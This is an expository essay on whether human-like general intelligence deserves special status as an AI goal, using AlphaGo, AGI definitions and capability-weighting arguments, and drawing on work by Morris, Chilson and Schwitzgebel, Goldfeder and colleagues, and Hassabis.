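# Whether human-like general intelligence is a privileged target for AI development

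## What AlphaGo, general intelligence and "privileged target" mean

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It won four games to one, according to Fast Company Middle East.

AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. It could not play draughts, read a sentence, or answer a question about the game it had just won. An ordinary adult can do all of that but would lose to AlphaGo at Go. Many people in AI nevertheless regard a machine with that adult's abilities as more advanced than AlphaGo, and as what the field is heading for. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023)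 calls human-level intelligence a "north-star goal" for many researchers, from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 to the mission statements of today's companies. Whether it deserves to be the goal depends on what "more advanced" means and on which kind of machine people have in mind, because the name AGI covers several kinds.

### How AlphaGo worked

A Go program could in principle choose its move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but with about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns, there are roughly 250^150 lines of play, too many for any computer to search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows the search. It covers the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and the version that played Lee worked similarly.

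One part of AlphaGo was a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and assigns a probability to each legal move. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters a computer adjusts to fit examples. The team trained this one on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time on positions not used in training. The team then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and shifted its parameters towards moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

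A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. When first trained, it memorised games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new positions from self-play, each from a different game.

Tree search joined the two networks. The program ran many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it followed the move *a* with the highest value of

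Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average score of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it. Early on, the bonus u steers the search towards moves a strong human might play. As N grows the bonus shrinks and the moves that have scored well take over. On reaching a new position the program scored it as

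V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

with v the value network's estimate and z the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. An even mix (λ = 0.5) worked best, winning at least 95% of games against the other variants. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that the most simulations had gone through.

All of this happened within limits that people had set. The program could take in only Go positions, and it could output only Go moves and an estimate of who was winning. People picked the game, wrote in its rules (which let the program work out the exact consequence of any move) and defined success as winning. They also supplied some handcrafted Go features for the playouts. Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, on the eve of the Seoul match, that the design drew on the Go expertise of researchers such as David Silver and Aja Huang, within a team of 15 to 20 people, and that the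 largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

Brundage also distinguished between general methods and the systems built with them, a distinction that much later argument relies on. Deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaGo, had already worked on Atari games and robots, so the method was fairly general, but the systems it produced were narrow. He thought the field had made progress on "general approaches for building narrow systems", which does not necessarily bring anyone much closer to building a general one.

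In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), makes a similar point about the company's later work. He calls its scientific models "highly specialized" and says that fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can connect different subjects. As a test, he says a true AGI would have to invent a game as deep as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found new strategies within Go. DeepMind is building the general systems he says science needs, so his view is a statement of aims as much as a finding. But his test does identify a limit of AlphaGo, which had no part in deciding what to work on.

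### Narrow, general, human-like, human-level

A narrow system works in only one or a few domains, however well it performs there. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including by learning, and it comes in degrees. The definition includes learning because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. Morris and colleagues make this point when they call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality.

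A system's capability profile is its level of performance on each of many tasks. AlphaGo's profile is very high for Go and zero for everything else. Human-like general intelligence has a broad profile with roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a human's, such as being good at conversation and poor at long division. A system is human-level across the board if it is at least as good as a human at every cognitive task, though it may be far better at many of them and need not resemble a human.

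"Human-like" here describes what a system can do, however it does it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they require human-like processes or only human-like results, and report that the field has no agreed definition. Morris and colleagues' first principle for defining AGI is to look at capabilities and ignore processes.

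Definitions of AGI describe different machines. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Murray Shanahan's definition, one of nine that Morris and colleagues review, requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already general enough to count. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. None of these definitions requires a system to have a human's weaknesses, though people often picture AGI as an artificial person.

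Language models show that a system can be general without being human-like. They write, translate, program and answer questions across most subjects. Yet *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) applied its framework to them and found a "jagged" profile, strong in some cognitive domains and very weak in others. One gap the paper emphasizes is that the models did not keep learning, so each new conversation had to supply the context again. People with that much knowledge can normally retain new information too. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a small change in phrasing or formatting can also flip a model's answer from right to wrong, in ways that are hard to predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that models differ from people in the kinds of failures they make as well as in how often they fail. New models will close some of these gaps, but the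 example holds as long as one such system has existed.

The opposite case, a system that is human-level across the board without being human-like, is so far only hypothetical. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to plot each AI system against a sample of people on all ten. One of their imagined systems beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. Its profile would lack the weaknesses that make a human profile recognisable. It might also have abilities with no human counterpart, since, as they note, some AI systems already have lidar perception (sensing distance with laser pulses) and can produce images directly. Ten faculties are fewer than "every cognitive task", and they ask for further scrutiny before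 anyone draws conclusions from such a result, but the example still shows that being human-level is different from being human-like.

Whether a system is "as good as a human" depends on which humans it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare them, at every level above the lowest, with adults who already have the skill in question. A program that plays chess like a middling club player would rank near the top against the secondary-school sample but around the middle among people who play chess. The choice also matters when comparing human-likeness with human-level performance. A perfect copy of one particular person would be as human-like as a machine could be, but both the copy and the person would fall short of human-level across the board if the standard were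 the best human at each task.

### Performance and generality in "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, classify systems by performance and generality. Performance has six levels, based on how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and is either narrow or general.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
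|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
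| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

AlphaGo sits at Level 4 in the narrow column, labelled "Virtuoso" in older discussions such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). AlphaZero is one level up, at Level 5. DeepMind built it after AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, and it mastered Go, chess and shogi starting from the rules alone. AlphaFold is also at Level 5, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. The placements are described as approximate, so the gap between AlphaGo and AlphaZero matters little, though Lee's win in the fourth game is consistent with a rating just short of "better than all humans".

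"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so it was rated Emerging overall. The paper doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most", or which ones.

The generality dimension is the cruder of the two, since it puts AlphaGo, which plays one game, in the same column as AlphaZero, which plays three. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

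Neither version specifies how to weigh generality against performance. ChatGPT in 2023 was more general and AlphaGo was three levels higher on performance, but the table does not rank one above the other. Calling either one more advanced requires a reason from outside the table.

### Four things "privileged" can mean

Calling human-like general intelligence a privileged target singles it out from all the other systems that people could build. Morris and colleagues observe that the concept of AGI serves as a goal, a prediction about where progress is going, and a marker for extreme risks. These uses are easy to confuse. At least four separate claims are involved, and each needs its own argument.

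The claim might be that a human-like system would be more capable. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted. A human-like system doesn't meet this standard against AlphaGo, because by definition it plays Go about as well as a human, which is not enough to beat AlphaGo. Calling it more capable therefore requires some way of weighing tasks against each other, such as by number or economic value. A general system could avoid this problem by using narrow ones as tools, and Hassabis expects future models to call on AlphaFold when they need a protein structure. A system that could use AlphaGo would match it at Go and do better at everything else, but it would no longer have a human-like profile of abilities.

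The claim might instead be that developers are more likely to build human-like general intelligence than the alternatives. This is a forecast that depends on costs, methods and what companies want. Developers may never build a very capable design because a cheaper one is good enough. Every human-like general system is a general system, so the probability that someone builds one cannot exceed the probability that someone builds a general system of any kind. Evidence that general AI is coming is therefore not enough to show that human-like AI is coming.

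A third claim is that AI must pass through human-like intelligence on the way to anything greater. AlphaGo gives a small reason to doubt this. Brundage pointed out that more hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength, and suggested that the same project 10 or 20 years later might have jumped straight from amateur to superhuman. But Go is a single skill, so this leaves open whether a system with thousands of skills would at some point have roughly a human's mix of them. A scale like the one in "Levels of AGI" doesn't settle the question either, because a system could pass through every level in the general column while remaining superhuman at some tasks and very weak at a few others, and so never be human-like.

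Finally, someone might mean that human-like intelligence is more worth building. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this is a question of values, though definitions of AGI tend to present it as a technical one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while Morris and colleagues want to count social and artistic value as well. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects AGI as a goal. Judgements of worth also affect forecasts, because a company that thinks AGI is worth building will spend money on it, which makes AGI more likely whether or not the company is right.

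## The case that human-like intelligence is one design among many

Several philosophers and AI researchers think the human mix of strengths is one of a huge number that a machine could have, and that no neutral scale ranks minds with different strengths. For example, calling a human-like AI more advanced than AlphaGo requires deciding how much skill at Go counts.

### When one system is clearly ahead of another

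System A is clearly ahead of system B if it meets the previous section's standard of being at least as good at every task and better at some. A then never falls behind, however people weight the tasks. But if B is better at even one task, B comes out ahead when that task gets nearly all the weight.

This standard gives only a partial order, which means it leaves some pairs of systems unranked. AlphaZero ranks above AlphaGo because it plays Go better and can play chess and shogi. AlphaGo and a human-like AI are unranked because each does something better than the other. Unranked pairs are common even on short lists. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), a paper on comparing AI systems that explain their answers, proposes leaderboards in which a system shares first place if no other system clearly beats it. In its invented example of nine systems with two scores each, five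 share first place.

Here is another invented example, with four tasks. A score of 60 is roughly what a competent adult would get.

| System | Go | Conversation | Programming | Cooking | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Human-like AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven AI | 10 | 95 | 95 | 40 | 60 |

Let w be the share of the weight that goes to Go. AlphaGo's weighted average is 100w. The human-like AI scores 60 on everything, so its average is always 60. AlphaGo therefore leads only when w is greater than 0.6.

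Counting every task equally still involves a choice of weights, because each task's influence depends on how people divide up the tasks. Suppose someone splits Go into openings, the middle game, endgames, capturing races and ko fights (a kind of repeated capture), and leaves the other three tasks alone. With equal weights across the resulting eight tasks, AlphaGo wins by 62.5 to 60. The overall score also depends on the rule for combining scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gets 58%, 16% or 0% for the same GPT-5 profile, depending on which kind of average he uses.

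All this proves that the ranking depends on the weights, not that all weightings are equally reasonable. Hardly anyone would give Go more than 60% of the weight on a list that includes conversation and programming. If the four weights were picked at random, with every combination equally likely, Go would get that much only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), and even less often on a longer list of unrelated tasks. That figure depends on how the tasks are split, for the reason just given. Still, the ordinary view that a human-like AI is more advanced than AlphaGo holds under nearly any weighting that people would take seriously.

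But it holds up because the human-like AI is broad. The uneven AI in the table also beats AlphaGo under about 84% of random weightings. Equal weights give an exact tie between the uneven AI and the human-like AI, and moving a little weight between cooking and programming, in either direction, breaks the tie. So disagreement about weights barely matters when people compare a broad system with AlphaGo. It matters a great deal when they compare two broad systems, as they do when they ask whether a *human-like* profile deserves special status.

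### The linear model of intelligence

Many accounts of AI progress assume that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. In this model, AI moves along the line from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which outperforms people in virtually every domain. They find the model in the work of Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom describes a machine that reaches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and then goes far past it. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" often assume the linear model too, since intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

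Critics object, in part, to using humans as a reference point on a single scale of intelligence. The reference point moves. For example, people regarded chess as a summit of human intellect until computers mastered it. It is also hard to justify choosing humans over apes, which presumably have general intelligence even though they lack human skills such as spelling. Language comes easily to humans and abstract logic doesn't, so a standard modelled on human cognition will tend to favour language over logic.

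They then imagine someone trying to build the scale properly. This person divides cognition into types of task, weights them, measures a system on each, and combines the results with a formula that heavily penalises incompetence at anything important. The resulting Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

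This objection would be much weaker if performance on all the tasks came from one underlying capacity, because different sensible tests should then roughly agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, and they see no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have a set of more specific intellectual abilities rather than one all-purpose ability. The evidence on humans supports them less than this suggests, since studies repeatedly find, as Fourati notes, that people who do well in one broad area tend to do well in others. But the claim that AI progress runs along a line requires this pattern to hold for machines too, and it need not.

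They too define generality by the range of goals and environments a system can handle, and they stress that everyone's range is limited. A person at the bottom of the sea can achieve almost nothing, and the same is true of a language model on a server in the desert without power. But they grant that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This large concession limits the argument about Model X and Model Y, because any two plausible models would rank a person above AlphaGo for breadth, though they might well give different rankings of a person and a language model.

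How far to take the point is an old dispute. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that all intelligent systems have to some extent, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities that no common standard can compare. One of their examples of realism is the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

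Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does in the environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight on that environment. The sum has the same form as the one in the Go example, with environments in place of tasks, so a realist of this kind has to explain where the weights come from.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) takes pluralism as far as anyone, describing intelligence as tied to a context and a task, impossible to measure on one scale, and generally a property of a larger system to which the individual agent belongs. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, which works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is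 intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Someone who accepts only the partial order avoids this problem, because they can still rank AlphaZero above AlphaGo and, for pairs that the order doesn't rank, ask people to state their weights.

### Whether AI must pass through a human-like stage

Even if intelligence were a single quantity, a machine that improved smoothly from below human level to above it would have to pass human level but might not resemble a human when it did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark but not everyone takes the same path. They ultimately reject the comparison because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

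A machine could surpass people at every ability without ever having a human-like mix of abilities. For example, it might start out worse than people at both programming and cooking, pass them at programming in year 3, and pass them at cooking in year 9. Between those years it would be superhuman at one and subhuman at the other, and by year 9 its programming would be far beyond any person's. To have a human-like mix at some point, it would need to reach human level in both at about the same time. With thousands of abilities, all of them would have to reach human level more or less together, which could happen if a single mechanism drove them all. If nothing links them, the machine will become at least human-level at everything only when its worst ability catches up, and by then its overall mix of abilities will not look much like a human's.

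Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, thinks today's chatbots are already on a path to general intelligence that is not human-like. She reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system that matches a normal human's cognitive behaviour, and she counts language models as general intelligences that are not strict AGIs. They combine material from many subjects and from text, images and sound, which chess and Go programs cannot do. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make things up and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. She calls AIs that combine extreme abilities with serious deficits "savant systems", and she classes both these and superintelligences as "hyperintelligent".

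Her forecast is based mainly on what developers want. She expects engineers to work on the deficits, but they have no reason to slow a system down or take away its memory just to match a definition. A chatbot with all its faults fixed would therefore still be better than a human in some respects, so it would not be a strict AGI. She concludes that superintelligence could arrive without strict AGI ever having existed. The argument is persuasive for abilities such as speed, where imitating a human would take extra work and make the system less useful. It is less persuasive for products meant to imitate people, such as a simulated patient for training doctors, but a few such products would not make human-like intelligence a necessary stage in AI development.

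Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that broad AI systems will not go through a human-like phase, because these systems have a different architecture and different goals from ours, and no evolutionary history of survival and reproduction. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and they distinguish acting like a human from working like one internally. If they are right, people who are waiting for a machine to behave like a person before they conclude that superintelligence is near may wait too long.

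Judging an unfamiliar system by its most embarrassing mistakes is also unreliable. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle seems, on the linear model, to rank far below us, because no person would make that error. But people fall for optical illusions that would look just as silly to a creature immune to them. The opposite mistake is to give a language model an IQ test and infer from a good score that it has the rest of a human's abilities. Whatever an IQ score indicates about a person depends on the fact that certain abilities go together in people.

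### How small the human range is

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of the case, drawing on biology, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody knows how to rank them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thinks people imagine a ladder of minds for the same reason they once imagined a ladder of species, although every living species has been evolving for equally long.

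Kelly pictures a space of possible minds instead of a ladder, with the human type "stuck in the corner somewhere". He expects engineers to explore other parts of this space, as they did with flight. Birds flap their wings, but people built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers, a combination unknown in nature. He thinks the main benefit of AI will likewise be that it thinks differently from us. He also thinks a close copy of human thought would require something very like human brain tissue, and that the closer the copy, the more it would cost compared with having a baby.

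The comparison with flight is a good reason not to assume that a useful machine must work like its natural counterpart. The claim that humans sit in a corner of the space of possible minds is harder to support, because it requires a map of that space and a way to measure distances on it. Kelly himself says that nobody has a single metric for intelligence, though he allows that he could be mistaken and that someone might yet discover one. He also predicted that none of the new minds would be general-purpose. That may still be true if it means that none will be best at everything, but it is wrong if it means that none will be broad, because language models already are. These models do support his point about how alien a broad system can be.

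Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, defines human-level AI and AGI differently. He imagines a company inviting the public to try its new AI. It cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and its makers explain that it is working as intended, because most people can't do these things either. He thinks people who ask for AGI want something else. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, which would make a true AGI a superset of all possible narrow AIs.

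If general intelligence means being able to learn any task a machine can learn, then humans lack it if there is even one such task they can't learn. Possible examples include estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, extracting passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of a retina whether its owner smokes. Yann LeCun, a leading researcher in neural networks, offers a thought experiment about another limit. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and he imagines a device that scrambles them in a fixed pattern from infancy. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and the scrambling would separate parts of the picture that belong together. A learning system that didn't assume neighbouring fibres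 carry related parts of the picture would learn equally well with any arrangement.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is extreme. It makes generality all or nothing, so a human and AlphaGo are equally "not general". If generality comes in degrees, Yampolskiy's examples show that humans are not at the top of the scale, which few people would dispute. He also remarks that a single agent with all the abilities of the machines of 2020 would already have been smarter than any one person, if performance is averaged over all possible problems. Few people would have said so at the time, presumably because they gave most weight to problems that people care about.

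His argument denies human-like machines a privileged place but still favors one design over others. He makes the real target a machine that can learn everything, which he treats as equivalent to superintelligence.

### "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, want to drop the term AGI. They argue that humans are specialists who don't notice their own specialization. In their view, evolution made humans good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising things, and people mistake this range for full generality because they seldom think of the tasks they are hopeless at. Hassabis has objected that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

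Their most striking example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers beat him and writing a program that does so is no longer difficult. He looks like a master because humans in general are bad at the game.

Chess programs' superiority to Magnus Carlsen shows that the best human performance at a task can be far below what is possible. But it is little evidence about how many tasks people can learn, which is what generality is about. Carlsen could be mediocre by machine standards at everything he does, including chess, and still be able to do vastly more things than a chess program. The fact that some animals can echolocate and humans can't is more relevant because it concerns range. So is the observation that, with limited time, memory and attention, a human can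 handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. But that is also true of any finite machine, so it doesn't show which finite system can handle more.

One scheme sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether the system must be able to do the tasks from the start or only be able to learn them. The second is whether those tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so it requires a system that can do important human tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure is based on performance in every computable environment. The scheme is helpful because people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often using different definitions.

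Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject each of the well-known ones for failing at least one of these requirements. Definitions that require success in every environment aren't feasible, because no system with finite resources could achieve it. Definitions that refer to human abilities are inconsistent, they say, because they call something general that isn't. This second objection is mostly about the word "general", since a definition that requires the range of a well-educated adult is consistent if "general" means "fairly broad". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that a misleading name does practical harm, because it has led people to make imitating humans the goal.

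The proposed replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. The proposal measures progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, rather than by a checklist, because the list of possible skills has no end.

The definition has some gaps. It sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a system that needed fifty years to learn plumbing would qualify. It also leaves "useful" undefined. The paper mentions economic value and social agreement as candidates and says the choice makes little difference to its argument, but the choice does affect the measure. If one system can learn any board game in an hour but never learns to cook, and another takes a month to learn each task, neither is clearly the faster learner. Ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of task is worth,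 which is the same weighting problem as in the Go example. Measuring speed also doesn't remove the need for a long list of tests. The paper faults OpenAI's definition because checking it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but checking a claim that a system can learn *any* human task also means trying it on a great many.

SAI is also probably not an alternative to generality. Goldfeder and colleagues say that adaptability includes the range of tasks a system can learn. Since the ability to learn is already part of general intelligence, SAI looks like a very demanding form of it, broader than any human's.

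The proposal does shift the required breadth from the trained system to the learning method. One method could produce a protein specialist and a separate laundry specialist, and the definition doesn't require a single trained system to have both skills. This is close to Brundage's distinction between general methods and the narrow systems people build with them, and developers who took SAI as their goal might well build something different from an artificial person. The authors say that anchoring benchmarks to human performance is beside the point in the long run, yet their definition still takes "any task humans can do" as its minimum and applies the test of usefulness only to tasks outside that list.

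## The case that human-like generality is special

Scored on a list of tasks, AlphaGo gets one very high score, for Go, and a person gets many middling ones. Defenders of general intelligence think these scores leave out the most important difference between them, which is that people were able to build AlphaGo, while AlphaGo can't build anything. DeepMind's researchers could not have beaten AlphaGo at Go, but they went on to make AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

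### The tool-making asymmetry

The argument has six steps.

1. People built AlphaGo with general abilities, such as reading research, designing programs and testing them.
2. An AI with the same general abilities could do the same kind of work.
3. If a system can build a narrow system and use it, the narrow system's skill counts among its own abilities.
4. A human-like AI therefore has AlphaGo's skill at Go within reach, along with the skill of any other narrow system that people could build.
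5. AlphaGo can neither build nor use other systems, so conversation and cooking stay out of its reach however long it runs.
6. The human-like AI can therefore come to match AlphaGo at Go and beat it at everything else, while AlphaGo can never catch up.

The argument depends most on step 3, which changes the comparison from how well a system performs now to how well it could perform after building or fetching what it needs. In the previous section's invented table, AlphaGo led if Go had more than 60% of the weight. If the human-like AI can use a copy of AlphaGo, its Go score rises from 60 to 100 while its other scores stay the same, so AlphaGo never leads, whatever the weights. This is also why generality isn't just one more skill on the list, since getting better at building systems can raise any score, not only the score for one task.

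Whether step 3 is true depends on why someone is asking. A client who wants correct accounts doesn't mind that the accountant used a spreadsheet, and for someone who only wants good Go moves, owning AlphaGo is as good as playing as well as it does. But tools don't count when the question is what a person can do alone. Nobody would say that a driver can run at 100 kilometres an hour, and using AlphaGo in a contest to find the best unaided player would be cheating.

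Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, similarly described general intelligence as the means of discovering and building narrow solutions. He concluded that there is no point in comparing general and narrow systems, because a general system can only beat a narrow one by creating a better narrow one. That is a good reason not to compare them when the general system must work unaided, but being able to create the better narrow system is a large advantage for anyone who cares about results.

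### Two pictures of an AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the asymmetry in a reply to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University. Richards had argued in a podcast interview that the need for specialisation counts against AGI, understood as a system that can do anything you want. Byrnes suspects that when Richards says "as general as a human", he is picturing a finished tool that already has its skills, like AlphaFold or a fancier language model. Byrnes has in mind an AI that can work out how to do what it can't yet do. If someone asked it to fold a protein, it would download AlphaFold, and if AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read papers and textbooks and try to invent it.

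As an example, Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. Could von Neumann build a state-of-the-art program for predicting protein structures? With a robotics lab and money for technicians, could he build a robot that directs traffic? With money for land and staff, could he set up a factory for new materials? Byrnes answers "maybe" each time. The three jobs have almost no expertise in common, but figuring out what kind of system would do each job, and getting it built, takes much the same expertise.

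Three tentative claims about one of the most gifted people of his century are weak evidence about a machine with an ordinary adult's abilities. But they do weaken the argument from specialisation, because they show how one ability could lead to many unrelated skills. Byrnes also readily accepts step 3. He thinks the term AGI should bring to mind an AI that calls on other AIs and builds new ones when the existing ones aren't good enough.

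### Breadth in people and in animals

Another argument reaches the same ranking without relying on tool-making. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. On this account, when people call a human more intelligent than AlphaGo, they mean that the human can apply their abilities to a vastly broader set of tasks, not that the human is better at arithmetic or processes information faster. They also argue that AlphaGo's success showed that playing Go doesn't require general intelligence after all.

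This is a proposed meaning for the word "intelligent", not a survey of how people use it, and someone who values depth over breadth could reject it. It also gives humans no special place. Shevlin and colleagues credit bees, migratory birds and crows with intelligence because these animals reach their goals in varied surroundings, and in 2019 they judged many animals to be well ahead of any AI in this respect.

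An animal can have broad abilities without being able to build specialist AI systems. A crow is general in Shevlin and colleagues' sense, and members of the crow family use tools, but a crow can't make a Go program. So far, only humans have used general ability to build superhuman specialists such as AlphaGo. That is the best reason to single out human-like generality, but it leaves open whether a system with a different makeup could build them too.

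### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" and "universal"

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and humans are highly specialised. As one example, he said humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough lines of play. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

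Hassabis claimed that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a suitably designed one can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Hassabis said that the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) are approximately such machines. In theory, he said, a system with this kind of architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He did not claim that humans have universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, which he connected with the no-free-lunch theorem.

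Goldfeder and colleagues replied for LeCun's side in the paper on Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing machines. They add that even if brains are, limited time, memory and attention still confine people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

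LeCun's side has the stronger case on the Turing-machine argument. Suppose a neural network needs a billion multiplications to assess one Go position. A person could do them with pencil and paper, but at one per second, without sleep, the first assessment would take almost 32 years. Following someone else's program is also different from learning to solve the problem. An ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. Hassabis evidently expects more of AGI than meeting the Turing-machine standard. Fortune (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, though by his account foundation models already meet that standard.

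Hassabis's better argument was that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. They did this with limited time, memory and attention, so those limits don't refute his argument. Limited memory explains why Magnus Carlsen loses to a chess computer, but it didn't stop people from building the computer. The problems humans can handle may be a tiny share of all possible problems, but they include aircraft design.

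LeCun established that human ability is not a natural maximum and that "general" can't sensibly mean "able to do anything". Neither point counts against the tool-making asymmetry, which requires only a very wide range. The two men may also disagree more about the word "general" than about future machines. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes LeCun as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and points out that most people would call that AGI.

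### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised.

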